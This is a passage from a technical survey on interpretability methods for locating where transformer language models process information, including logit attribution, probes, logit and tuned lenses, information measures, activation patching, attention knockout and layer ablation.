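| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 |

Layer 1 has no direct contribution because its negation mark doesn't point towards either answer, although layer 3 depends on that mark. Layer 2 seems to work against "Paris". Going by the direct contributions alone, ablating layer 2 should raise the difference by 2, but the difference falls by 1 because layer 3 also depends on the capital mark.

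Real models show the same gap. In the twelve-layer model that Oskin studied, the later half of the layers gets about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 components with the most credit in the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, and doing the same in the earlier half changed 29 percent. Later layers get inflated credit because they write more directly to the dimensions that the unembedding reads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports a related case in DeepMind's Chinchilla model answering multiple-choice questions. A set of 45 heads and MLP steps accounted for nearly all of the performance through direct effects, but one component with a high direct effect acted mostly through other heads, which pick out the letter of the correct answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that measuring such indirect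 effects requires other methods, such as causal interventions.

The signs of the components' contributions also matter when adding them up. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically twenty times as large as the net total. If positive and negative contributions cancel, 53 of the model's 46,080 components are enough to reach 90 percent of the total, compared with 23,971 if signs are ignored. A layer's total can therefore be close to zero even though its components make large contributions in both directions.

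*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) combines direct attribution with paths. Its method, ALTI-Logit, first computes how many points each attention step adds by reading from each position, then uses ALTI to divide those points among the input words. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". One position contributes 10 points and is half "upon", and another contributes 4 points and is a quarter "upon", so "upon" gets 5 + 1 = 6 points. Earlier layers therefore affect which words get the credit, but the points still belong to the layer that added them.

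The paper tested this on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. ALTI-Logit identified that word more reliably than gradient scores or word deletion did. Its advantage over the same method without the ALTI step was clearest when the word was far from the prediction. The layers that changed the score most also tended to be those where the explanation best matched the grammar. In one example of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, these were layers 28, 35 and 40 of 48. The method is designed to find the layers where attention adds the answer to the score, but an earlier layer may have identified which noun is the subject.

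### Why the model attended there

Rollout, ALTI, the routes and direct logit attribution all take the attention weights from the actual run as given. They can show that information moved from "Spain" to "?" in layer 2, but not why "?" attended to "Spain" rather than to "capital". A word can influence where attention goes without any of its own vector moving along the edge. Nesting depth seems to have this kind of influence in the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, since it affects where the second layer attends. A flow-tracking method that fixes the weights does not count this influence.

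The missing part can be large. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, compare the original run with one that masks some words of the prompt, and keep the response fixed. Masking changes both the attention weights P and the value vectors V, so they split the change in a head's output into two parts:

ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

Here Δ is the difference between the two runs, and the bar marks their average. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.8 and the value there is the single number 10, so the position contributes 8. In the masked run, the weight is 0.5 and the value is 6, so it contributes 3. The contribution falls by 5, of which the change in value accounts for 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 and the change in weight for 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the weight were fixed at 0.8, the contribution would fall by only 3.2. DeltaTrace then carries such differences back through the whole model to the input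 words. The method is less simple than ordinary attribution because it requires a second run and a choice of what to mask.

Fixed attention weights may be enough to find the layer where context arrives, but they aren't enough to explain how the model selected that context. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes testing attributions both with attention fixed and with attention recomputed after each change. The first test measures what the words contributed along the routes the model used, and the second also includes the effect of changes to those routes.

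### Tests on decoder models

A faithful attribution gives high scores to words that affect the output. The usual test deletes or masks the highest-scoring words first and measures how quickly the probability of the model's response falls. Liang and colleagues used this test to compare seven methods on Qwen3-8B, with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. Their main score, RISE, is lower when the probability falls faster.

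Information Flow Routes beat four of the six other methods, including one that perturbs the input directly, on all 13 tasks, but lost to DeltaTrace on 11 tasks and to FlashTrace, another recent method, on 12. The gap between the routes and DeltaTrace varied a lot with the task. When the model had to follow a variable through four assignments, the routes scored 0.102 and DeltaTrace 0.101 (lower is better). On maths problems, the routes scored 0.354, hardly better than direct perturbation at 0.380, while DeltaTrace scored 0.232. Fixed attention weights could be part of the reason, but the methods differ in other ways too. For instance, DeltaTrace separates words that support the response from words that oppose it.

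In reasoning tasks, the path can also run through several predictions, because a word in the question may affect the answer only through a sentence that the model wrote in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) joins attributions across these generated tokens. In all 40 comparisons, on two datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this was more faithful than attributing the output in a single step, by 11 percent on average.

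Tests of these methods can mislead, as Huang and Chan found with one earlier measure. It kept more words for methods whose scores were higher on average, which made those methods look better. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 on this measure, while Value Zeroing kept 8 and got 0.032. When every method kept the same expected number of words, Value Zeroing beat random scores on this data. But across their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was clearly best at finding words sufficient for the prediction, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan didn't test rollout or the routes, but their result is a reason to treat small differences between methods with caution.

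A bigger limitation for localisation is that these tests check which words matter, not which layers. In the two-token example, the first token's share after 12 layers is above 0.99 at r = 0.5 and 0.93 at r = 0.2. The first token ranks highest in both cases, so a deletion test would rate them equally. Yet half of the second token's content arrives in layer 1 at r = 0.5, compared with a fifth at r = 0.2.

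## At which layer can the relevant information be read out?

Attribution methods follow information through the model. A more direct approach is to read the hidden state after each layer and check whether it contains the information yet. This tests for presence, the weakest of the five meanings of "involved". Researchers often want to know where the information arrived or where the model transformed it, and they can easily pick the wrong layer if they rely on these readings.

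### Probes and their controls

Probes are the usual tool for reading a hidden state. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used them to study why models are bad at counting letters. For each layer, they trained a matrix W that turns the hidden state h into one score per possible count:

z = W h

The probe's answer is the count with the highest score. If that answer is correct much more often than chance on new words, the count is linearly decodable from that layer.

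The tested models were Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Probes could read letter counts from early and middle layers, even though the accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. MLP steps in the last two layers then lowered the score of the correct answer.

A high probe accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can memorise which label goes with which word. Datta and colleagues prevented this by never using the same word in both training and testing. Another common safeguard is Hewitt and Liang's control task. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe on these labels, and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real task. If the two probes are equally accurate, high accuracy on the real task is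 weak evidence about the model.

Controls can change the conclusion drawn from a probe's accuracy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to read the colour of an object, and the right colour was among their top ten answers more than 82 percent of the time. The control task showed that six such results were false positives, because the probes relied on how common each colour was in the data.

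### Where accuracy peaks and where it rises

Suppose we train a probe on each layer of a five-layer model to detect whether a question contains "not". Each probe reads the hidden state at "?", and half of the questions contain "not", so accuracy before layer 1 is 0.50, or chance.

| Layer (of 5) | Probe accuracy | Gain over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
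| 3 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Probe accuracy rises most at layer 3 and peaks at layer 5, but layer 5 contributes almost nothing. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so a probe would still reach 0.91 after layer 5 if that layer did nothing.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, proposed looking at these gains instead of the peak. They define two versions, where Acc is the probe's accuracy and [hᵢ; hᵢ₋₁] means that the probe sees the states after both layers side by side:

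simple gain = Acc(hᵢ) − Acc(hᵢ₋₁)

conditional gain = Acc([hᵢ; hᵢ₋₁]) − Acc(hᵢ₋₁)

The conditional version still credits a layer that adds useful information while erasing other information. To compare tasks, they divide each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains. With simple gains, layer 3's share in the example is 0.28 / 0.42, or 67 percent.

They applied this to seven BERT models for different languages, each with 12 layers. Two of the tasks were to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on (its parent) and to find the parent's parent. In the English model, accuracy peaked at layer 5 for parents and layer 6 for grandparents, but the largest gain was at layer 1 for both. The gap between the peak and the largest gain was even wider for naming the part of speech of words in a less usual role. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 and the largest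 gain came at layer 1.3. Across the grammar tasks, the first three layers accounted for between 61 and 77 percent of the total gain on average.

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features most useful to the probes are surprisingly shallow, but they warn that the results aren't robust. For words in a less usual role, the peak ranged from layer 4 in the Finnish model to layer 11 in the German one.

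Accuracy can't exceed 1, so if it is already close to 1 at one layer, the next layer can't show a large gain, however much it adds. A gain shows only that the information became easier for this probe to read. Attention may have brought it in from another position, or the MLP step may have put information that was already there into a simpler form.

### The belief layer

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also reject the layer with the highest probe accuracy, for the same reason. Their probe for a concept such as toxicity is the direction from the average hidden state of non-toxic examples to that of toxic ones. A state's score is how far it lies along this direction. They define the belief layer as the one where the average score of examples with the concept rises most steeply, and they require the probe's accuracy there to be within 2 to 8 percent of its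 peak.

In the five-layer example, this condition rules out layer 3, because 0.80 is too far below 0.92. If the scores rise as accuracy rises, the belief layer is layer 4. Three reasonable rules therefore give three different layers for the same five numbers.

Palit and colleagues found these belief layers, with the probe's accuracy in brackets:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers, counted from 0) | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers, counted from 0) |
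|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 (90.0%) | 14 (90.9%) |
| Sentiment | 21 (80.1%) | 15 (63.0%) |
| Multi-step reasoning | 15 (87.6%) | 9 (76.5%) |
| Truthfulness | 14 (88.2%) | 1 (55.2%) |

They describe the belief layer as where the model is actively constructing the concept, but their own toxicity results make this doubtful. Probes could read toxicity from early layers in both models. In Gemma, most of the signal came from two features in the first layer, one responding to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The toxicity direction may grow fastest at layer 22, but the model seems to detect toxic words much earlier. The score also depends on the length of the hidden state vector, which tends to grow with depth in decoders, so the rule may favour late layers.

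The truthfulness result for Llama was 55.2 percent accuracy, barely above chance, so there was hardly any information about truthfulness to locate. A belief layer also doesn't have to affect the next word. In Gemma, removing features behind the toxicity score more than halved the score without changing the predicted token.

### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither labels nor training. It takes the hidden state after layer l and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix U, as if there were no more layers:

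LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) U

The result is a next-token prediction for each layer. In the three-layer toy model from the first section, no city has any points after layer 1, "Madrid" leads after layer 2, and "Paris" leads after layer 3. The lens correctly shows where the answer changes but, like direct logit attribution, does not show the negation mark that layer 1 added.

The lens can suggest more than one layer for a single answer. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) applied it to questions about a set of documents, only one of which was relevant. The correct token usually first became the top prediction in the middle or later layers, but it could lose that rank before settling there in a later layer. The gap between the layer where it first ranked top and the layer where it settled was widest when the relevant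 document was in the middle of a long context.

The logit lens hardly works in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used it on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token at that position. The lens is also biased towards certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

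Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Later layers may add roughly the same vector to every state, and the lens leaves it out. Layers may also represent the same information along different directions, while the unembedding reads only the directions that the last layer uses. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗ hₗ + bₗ)

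The tuned lens learns Aₗ and bₗ by matching the model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning information about the task that the model lacks. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased.

The choice of lens can shift the layer at which information first becomes readable by half the model's depth. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines how a 12-layer model gets from "best" to "worst" when it completes a phrase about "the best of times". The logit lens shows the relevant steps only at layers 9 to 11, counting from 0. The tuned lens shows them from layer 3, and it decodes part of the MLP step at layer 5 as "opposite".

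A tuned lens may show an answer at an early layer before the model has computed it. The matrix Aₗ might learn that states of a certain kind usually lead to "worst", and so give that word before any layer has worked out the opposite of "best". The reading then shows only that the answer is predictable from the state. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this worry by removing the directions that most affected the lens. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, so the lens relies at least partly on features the model uses.

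### Mutual information with the answer

Instead of trying to predict the answer from a hidden state, some researchers measure the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Computing this exactly is impractical for vectors with thousands of numbers, so Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimate it from similarities using a method called InfoRidge.

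For a batch of texts, they make one table of how similar each pair of hidden states is, and another of how similar the embeddings of the correct next tokens are. They scale each table G so that its diagonal sums to 1, and compute its entropy:

H(G) = −tr(G log G)

Write Z for the hidden states, Y for the correct tokens and ∘ for multiplying two tables entry by entry. The estimate is then

I(Z; Y) ≈ H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y)

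It is high when texts with similar hidden states also have similar answers.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as family-relationship puzzles and commonsense questions. The estimate typically rose with depth, peaked before the last few layers and then fell. Their clearest data come from GPT-2 small, which continued number sequences that rise by a fixed step and wrap around after a certain number. In the unfamiliar sequences, that number differed from the one used in training. The accuracies below are for answers read directly from each layer.

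| Layer (of 12) | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 73% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41% |

Chang and colleagues call the peak a "generalization ridge". They argue that the layers around it hold features that carry over to new cases, while the last layers memorise the training data. The fall in accuracy on unfamiliar sequences after layer 10 fits this account. However, the estimate more than halves between layers 11 and 12, while both accuracies hardly change. The state after layer 12 still gives every familiar answer correctly, so the model can't have lost half of its information about them. More likely, the last layer rearranges the states so that the similarities between them no longer match the similarities between the answers.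 A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of lost information unless behaviour also gets worse.

The ridge isn't at a fixed depth either. GPT-2 small had no peak when Chang and colleagues cut it to eight layers. In a news summarisation task, the peak came in the early to middle layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

InfoRidge also measures gain as I(ΔZ; Y), where ΔZ is the difference between the hidden states after two successive layers. This gain was largest in the middle layers. Because ΔZ leaves out the old state, the measure excludes information that a layer only passes along, but it would still give a high score to a layer that writes a repeat of what the stream already contains. Kunz and Kuhlmann's conditional gain avoids this problem because the probe also receives the previous state.

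### Information that a given reader can use

V-usable information measures only what a specified family of readers, V, can extract from a state:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

The last term is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the best reader in V assigns to the correct answer when given h. The term before it is the same quantity for a reader that isn't given h. Processing a state can't create ordinary mutual information, but it can increase V-usable information by putting the answer into a form that the reader can use.

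*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang et al., 2025) uses this to study answers the model can take from a given context. Each prompt states a fact, such as that Danielle Darrieux is a native French speaker, and then asks for it in other words. The paper reads the layers only with the logit lens. If the lens gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.05 after one layer and 0.60 after the next, −ln p falls from 3.0 to 0.5, so the second layer has added 2.5 units of usable information.

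In the models tested, usable information rose steadily over a run of intermediate layers and then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it was generally higher in the intermediate layers than in the last layer. The change in the distribution of hidden states when the prompt includes the context served as a stand-in for usable information that can be computed without correct answers. This change was largest at layer 25 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 23 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B.

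Unlike the drop in GPT-2 small, this late decline affects the answers. When Yuan and colleagues read Llama 2 7B's answers from its best layer instead of its last, the share of exact matches rose from 54 to 71 percent. The improvement came entirely from facts the model couldn't recall without the context, for which the share rose from 43 to 66 percent. For facts it already knew, the share fell from 91 to 87 percent. So the last layers seem to weaken some answers from the context while helping with facts the model has stored.

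When the measure uses the logit lens, however, it misses information that the lens cannot decode. A steep rise may therefore mean that new information arrived from the context, or that a layer rotated existing information towards the directions that the unembedding reads.

### When nothing can be read

A layer may contain the relevant information even if the logit lens doesn't show an answer there. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, as with the negation mark in the toy model.

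Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capitals, with six models, two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Mistral-7B (32 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). For each task, Nadaf computed the average difference between hidden states from prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt often made the model do the task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked in more than 10 percent of cases, while the logit lens, used without the vector, had the right answer among its top ten tokens in less than 10 percent of cases at every layer. The reverse happened in only 3.

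Nadaf tried a simplified tuned lens on 14 gaps, and it closed only one. A two-layer probe, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns, did better, reading the answer in 5 of the 10 combinations and passing the control task. In those five, the information was present in a form the lens couldn't read.

The other five are harder to interpret. The answer may have been present in a form that none of the probes could read, or absent until the added vector specified the task. The two success rates also aren't quite comparable, because steering usually counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens succeeded only if it ranked the answer's own token among its top ten.

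The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the lens could decode answers only at about layers 28 to 32. A study that used only the lens would therefore identify the end of the model and miss early layers where a change can determine which task the model carries out.

Using a more powerful probe reduces the risk of missing information, but it increases the risk that the probe works out the answer itself.

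## How do interventions find the layers a task depends on?

A probe can read information from a hidden state that the model may not use, so testing whether the answer depends on that state requires changing it during the run. Repeating this at every layer shows how the effect varies with depth. The results depend on what the experimenter changes and what they replace it with, so two valid interventions on the same model can identify different layers.

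### Causal mediation analysis

The idea comes from causal statistics. Suppose a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, and aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin.

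They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their example, this ratio is about 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and about 13.1 after "The man said that". The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Two more runs show how much of this passes through a given neuron:

- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse" in the text, but give the neuron the value it has in the "man" sentence.
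- **Direct effect:** write "man", but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

If setting the neuron to its "man" value raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1, a small part of the total effect.

In GPT-2 small (12 layers, counted from 0), swapping the attention weights of ten heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Changing neurons had the largest effects in the embeddings and the first layer. These results are compatible because the neuron experiments changed the state at the profession word, while the attention experiments changed which words a later pronoun attended to.

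### Activation patching

The run for the indirect effect is already a form of activation patching, since it copies an internal value from one run into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with whole hidden states to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers) recalls facts. Their version, causal tracing, uses three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store the hidden state at every position after every layer. The model predicts "Seattle".
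2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which hides the subject from the model. "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the hidden state at one position and one layer with the state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from what they receive.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every combination of position and layer, which gives a grid of effects. To make the effects comparable, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express each one as a share of the probability that the corruption removed:

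effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

In one example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or 0.54. The effect is 0 if restoring the state doesn't change the probability, and 1 if it returns the probability to its clean value.

Meng and colleagues averaged the unscaled differences in the right answer's probability over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 (of 48, counted from 0) raised it by 8.7 points, so a single hidden state can carry a large part of what the model needs to give the right answer.

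Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use the scaled version because the same corruption lowers the probability much more in some models than in others. But if the corruption hardly lowers the probability, the scaled formula divides by a number close to zero, and small fluctuations look like large effects. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values from bar charts, therefore checks that no example has a gap close to zero. It also keeps scores outside the range from 0 to 1, including negative scores, which mean that restoring the state made the answer worse.

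The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logit differences. Suppose "Seattle" had only one competitor. The logit difference between them would be 2.48 in the clean run, −6.91 in the corrupted run and 0 in the restored run. The restoration that scores 0.54 on probabilities would then score 6.91 / 9.39, or 0.74, on logit differences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference. A probability that is already near zero in the corrupted run can't fall much further, so measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. For answers of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* and Yoon and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and compare the two totals.

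The corrupted prompt determines which information the experiment can trace. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds states that depend on the landmark, and using an Italian version of the sentence instead finds those that depend on the language. Researchers can't make this choice with noise, which also produces embeddings unlike any the model was trained on. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer to swap the subject for a similar one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) follows their advice, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a sentence about the subject's sport.

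### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing puts a hidden state from a clean run into a corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the model's answer. Putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. The two tests can give very different curves across layers.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an example in which two components feed a third. Suppose the components are in layers 5, 9 and 15 of a 24-layer model, and only the one in layer 15 affects the answer directly. It may need input from both of the others, or either one may be enough. The table shows the effect of patching one component's output at a time.

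| Layer (of 24) | Both inputs needed: restoring | Both inputs needed: corrupting | Either input enough: restoring | Either input enough: corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose layer 15 combines inputs from two earlier layers. If the model needs both inputs, restoring one layer's output at a time identifies layer 15 but misses the two earlier layers. If either input is enough, corrupting one layer's output at a time also misses them. Real models contain both arrangements, so a single peak from only restoring or only corrupting outputs is weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

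The test's sensitivity also depends on whether it restores or corrupts a state. Restoring one state often has little effect because everything around it is still corrupted, while corrupting one state can easily break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ in only one respect, which makes restoring more sensitive and corrupting less so.

Joshi and colleagues also advise testing both directions, but they treat this as only a step towards showing that a component is necessary. An average effect over many prompts doesn't show that the model would have failed on a particular prompt without the component, because other components might have been enough on that prompt.

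### Hidden states, outputs and single sources

A restored hidden state includes the contributions of every layer below it, so measuring what one layer adds requires patching only the output of its attention step or its MLP step. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.

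They also combined the two approaches by restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of it. A low-layer state therefore seems to identify the subject without yet containing the fact, and the model needs the later MLP steps to use it. Patching hidden states alone would have given both low-layer and higher-layer states high scores.

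An attention output mixes information from many words, so patching all of it doesn't show which word mattered. Yoon and colleagues replace only the part that comes from a chosen group of tokens G. At position t, that part is

c = Σₕ (Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ) Wₕ, with h running over heads and s over the tokens in G

Here aₜₛ is the attention weight in head h, vₛ is the value vector that the head reads from token s, and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. They subtract this part from the attention output o and add the corresponding part from the paired prompt:

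o_new = o − c_current + c_paired

The head with two-number vectors in the section on context mixing adds (0, 1) from "not", (1, 0) from "Spain" and (1, 0) from "?", so its output is (2, 1). Suppose "now" would contribute (0, −1) instead of the (0, 1) from "not". Replacing only that contribution, and keeping those of "Spain" and "?" the same, changes the output to (2, −1).

This lets researchers follow one source of context along a chosen route, such as from "not" to "capital" and then to the last position. The swap includes both the attention weight and the value vector, so a large effect may mean that the head attended differently or that the word's state held different information. Yoon and colleagues patched the weights and values separately to distinguish these two causes.

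It usually makes sense to start with whole hidden states and then narrow the search to outputs and heads, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. They leave path patching for last. With this method, a patch reaches only one chosen later component, which shows whether two components interact directly.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops information from moving between positions instead of replacing it, as patching does. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find the layers where information about a subject reaches the last position. Before the softmax that produces the attention weights, they set the attention score from one chosen position to another to minus infinity, so the corresponding weight becomes exactly zero. They do this for every head in a range of layers, run the model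 on the ordinary prompt and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls.

When knockout blocks an edge, the weights on the other edges increase because the weights must still sum to one. In the two-number example, the weights are 0.1 on "not", 0.5 on "Spain" and 0.4 on "?". Blocking "Spain" raises the other two to 0.2 and 0.8, which doubles the contribution from "not" and changes the head's output from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Setting the value vector of "Spain" to zero, as Value Zeroing does, would instead give (1, 1).

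This matters most for the first position, which often takes a large share of the attention whatever word is there. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, but by at most 40 percent when they left the edge to the first position open. Knockout experiments should therefore report results with that edge open, or the effect of the first position may be mistaken for an effect of the subject.

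Knockout tests only the edges it blocks. If "capital" has already received information from "not", blocking the edge from "?" to "not" doesn't stop that information from reaching "?" through "capital". A small effect therefore shows only that the model can do without the direct edge in those layers, and it may still need the information.

### Ablating layers

The simplest way to test a whole layer is to skip it. The experimenter replaces the outputs of its attention and MLP steps with zero at every position, so the residual stream reaches the next layer unchanged. Mean ablation instead replaces each output with its average over a dataset. This keeps what the layer adds to every text and removes only what is specific to the current one.

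Researchers often ablate only part of a layer. Hase and colleagues zeroed the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens in five neighbouring layers and measured what share of the original probability this removed. Geva and colleagues zeroed either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers, then counted how many words related to the subject they could still read from a later hidden state. That experiment identifies the layers that build up the subject's state, which may not be the layers that determine the answer.

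Ablation needs no second prompt, which is useful when no natural comparison exists. But it removes everything the layer does. If the model can't complete "The Colosseum is in" when a layer is skipped, that may be because the layer handles the landmark or because it handles English grammar. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses patching by default and offers zero ablation for cases without a contrasting pair.

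Still, ablation sometimes detects a contribution that a gentler intervention misses. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) first applied Meng and colleagues' method to attention in Qwen and DeepSeek models, holding attention outputs at their corrupted values while restoring a state. This hardly reduced the effect of the restoration, even in the layers where attention had scored highest. Blocking the attention outputs altogether, which tests something different, did show that early attention layers contribute to recalling facts.

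### How wide should the window be?

Many of these experiments change several neighbouring layers at once, because changing a single layer often has no measurable effect. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the words outside the subject one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, the probability hardly changed. Blocking it across more neighbouring layers at once had a clear effect. They used nine layers at a time for GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and five for GPT-J, which has 28.

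A wider window makes an effect easier to detect but harder to trace to a particular layer. Suppose the model reads "not" only in layer 20 of 48. With a window of nine layers, every window centred on layers 16 to 24 includes layer 20, so the curve shows a plateau nine layers wide. The edges of the plateau still identify the layer, because the first window with an effect covers layers 12 to 20, the last covers layers 20 to 28, and they share only layer 20. This method works only if the model reads "not" in a single layer.

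When two layers are involved, even the peak can be at the wrong layer. Suppose that layers 10 and 12 both bring in "not" and either is enough. Blocking one layer at a time has no effect. Blocking a three-layer window has an effect only when the window covers both, so the curve has a single sharp peak at layer 11, which never brings in "not".

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, either together in a window of layers or one layer at a time, and summed the single-layer effects. The peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of three, five and ten layers, respectively. They suggest that restoring several layers together may keep corrupted information from entering between them, or that the layers may do something together that none of them does alone. In either case, the effect belongs to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

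Windows are also cut short near the ends of the model, which skews the results there. Hase and colleagues used a ten-layer window in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while their result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4, and peaks cluster at layers 5 and 24. With smaller windows, these peaks move to the first and last layers.

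A window of the same width also covers a larger share of a model with fewer layers. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL but more than a third of GPT-J, where *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also uses a ten-layer window. Yoon and colleagues use four-layer windows that move two layers at a time, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports results for single layers and for windows of two and four. Reporting several widths seems better because readers can see whether the peak stays in place as the window narrows. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and widening the window only if the effects are too small.

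### Reading a layer curve

The three-layer toy model from the first section shows how the interventions differ. The clean question is "What is not the capital of Spain?" and the corrupted one has "now" instead of "not". The score for "Paris" minus the score for "Madrid" is 1 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 3. The table shows the share of this gap that each intervention restores in the corrupted run or removes in the clean run. We assume that only "?" reads from "not".

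| Intervention | Layer 1 (of 3) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the state at "not" just before this layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the state at "?" just after this layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the edge from "?" to "not" in this layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only this layer's output at "?" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace this layer's output at "?" with zero | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

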